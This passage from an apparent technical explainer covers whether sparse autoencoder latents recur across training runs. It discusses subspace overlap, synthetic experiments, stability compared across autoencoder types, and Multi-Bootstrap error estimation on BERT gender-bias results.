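Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether unstable latents from different runs share a subspace. They found the subspace that best fits the unstable directions of one run, then measured how much of the squared length of another run's unstable directions lies in it. The subspace fitted the other run almost as well as the run it came from. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one run worked nearly as well on another.

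However, the subspace is not small. The unstable directions have an effective rank (roughly, the number of dimensions they occupy) of about 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with about 620 for the stable ones. A random 500-dimensional subspace would contain 65 per cent of the squared length of a typical direction, so some overlap between runs is guaranteed. The classifier is better evidence that unstable latents come from a particular region that recurs.

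One synthetic example has 100 known feature directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty are unrestricted, and the other 20 lie in a single plane. Each artificial activation is the sum of eight randomly chosen directions. Autoencoders trained on these activations recovered the 80 unrestricted directions almost perfectly in every run. Latents for the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time and matched the true directions poorly. However, the subspaces these latents spanned were more similar across runs than expected by chance.

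The autoencoders probably recovered the plane only roughly. In a plane, a random direction has a 25 per cent chance of matching a given latent at the 0.7 threshold. If another run had 20 latents pointing in random directions within the plane, at least one would match that latent 99.7 per cent of the time. The observed rate was much lower, which suggests that many of the learned latents pointed partly out of the plane.

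It is possible in principle to find the 20 directions. Gerasimov and colleagues also took activations with exactly one active unstable latent, subtracted the parts that the stable latents explained, and grouped what was left into clusters. The centres of the clusters were much closer to the true directions. The autoencoders had therefore failed to use information in the data about the individual directions. In the time-of-day example, by contrast, no direction is special. They also acknowledge that their synthetic model shows one way for instability to arise, and that unstable latents in real models may have other causes.

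### Does more agreement mean more truth?

Some changes to training make autoencoders agree more. The table lists four of the autoencoder types that Gerasimov and colleagues compared on GPT-2. Explained variance measures how well the autoencoder rebuilds the activations.

| Type | How it keeps few latents active | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | Penalises the sum of the latents | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
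| Hierarchical TopK | Keeps the largest, at several sparsity levels | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | Learns a threshold for each latent | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | Keeps the 64 largest | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |

In these rows, better reconstruction generally goes with less stability. But with more active latents, a JumpReLU autoencoder had the same explained variance as a TopK autoencoder (0.902) and a third as many unstable latents.

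Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small penalty on squared weights to TopK autoencoders for Pythia-70M. Among latents still in use, the share that recurred across three seeds rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. But the penalty also eliminated about 90 per cent of the latents, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 in one setting. The number of shared latents therefore rose much less than the percentage did, from fewer than 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from the smaller set of latents, but they did not test this by training a small autoencoder without the penalty.

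They also measured whether adding a latent's direction to the model's activations changed the text it wrote in the way the label predicted. This worked in 6.3 per cent of trials without the penalty and 13.0 per cent with it. But 115 of the 300 latents sampled from the penalised autoencoder had no valid label and were left out. Counting them all as failures would lower the second rate to 8.0 per cent, and the improvement could then easily be chance.

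Training runs can agree without revealing anything true about the network. If every autoencoder starts from the same seed, all the runs will be identical. Paulo and Belrose mention that a well-known public collection of autoencoders used one seed throughout, which may have inflated the agreement that another group found between adjacent layers. Principal components are also the same in every run (up to sign, and provided no two have the same variance), but this doesn't show that the network uses them as separate features. Repeating the training reveals errors that vary with the seed, but not errors that the training method makes every time.

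Disagreement between runs doesn't prove that a claim about a latent is wrong. The latent for Supreme Court citations responds to those citations whether or not another run finds it. Gerasimov and colleagues also built an autoencoder from the most stable latents of many runs and trained it a little further. Some of its latents became less stable, which suggests that unstable latents help with reconstruction.

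### Resampling both runs and inputs

A study with several runs and a limited set of test inputs has two sources of sampling error. If we average a score over $R$ runs and $n$ inputs, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma_r^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma_x^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_{rx}^2}{Rn}$$

where $\sigma_r^2$ is the variance between runs, $\sigma_x^2$ is the variance between inputs, and $\sigma_{rx}^2$ is the variance in how particular runs perform on particular inputs. Suppose the AUROC of the best dog unit has a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs. With five runs, the standard error of the average is at least 0.022, however many pictures we use.

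The Multi-Bootstrap of Sellam and colleagues estimates the combined error from sampling training runs and inputs, without separating the two sources. It resamples runs and inputs separately, typically 1,000 times, and each time averages the scores of the resampled runs on the resampled inputs. The spread of these averages is the estimate.

They applied it to two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT, both using training text with swapped pronouns. One method continued training each of the 25 existing models on this text, and the other trained 25 new models on it from scratch. They measured bias as the correlation, over 60 occupations, between a model's gender associations and actual employment statistics. This correlation averaged 0.256 for the first method and 0.192 for the second.

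| What the bootstrap resamples | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|
| Runs only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

Resampling only the runs would have supported a confident conclusion that training from the start was better, but only for these 60 occupations.

Comparing the same runs before and after a change can make a test much more sensitive. Among the original models, the bias correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the seed. But the first method changed existing models, so each changed model could be compared with its own original. The correlation fell by an average of 0.162 (p = 0.001).

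The bootstrap is unreliable with very few runs. If all five runs contain a dog unit, every resample does too, so the bootstrap gives a recurrence rate of 100 per cent with no uncertainty. The exact calculation at the start gives a lower bound of 55 per cent.

### Retraining the network underneath

Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Jedryszek and Crook each compared autoencoders trained on a single fixed network. Their results can't show whether a retrained network would contain the same features, however many autoencoders they train. If a latent recurs in 95 of 95 further autoencoders, its probability of appearing in another autoencoder on that network is at least 0.97. Its probability of appearing in a retrained network has no lower bound above zero, because the only network examined is the one where the latent was found.

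To test whether networks learn the feature, we would train several networks from different seeds and at least one autoencoder on each. We would then match latents across networks by the correlation between their activations on the same text. If the networks already exist and we can train only ten autoencoders, training one on each of ten networks is more informative about this claim than training all ten on a single network.

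Training a second autoencoder on each network would help explain why a latent has no match after retraining. The new network may lack the feature, or its autoencoder may have missed it. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, about a quarter of one autoencoder's latents typically had no match in another autoencoder trained on the same network. One missing latent is therefore weak evidence that a retrained network has not learned the feature.
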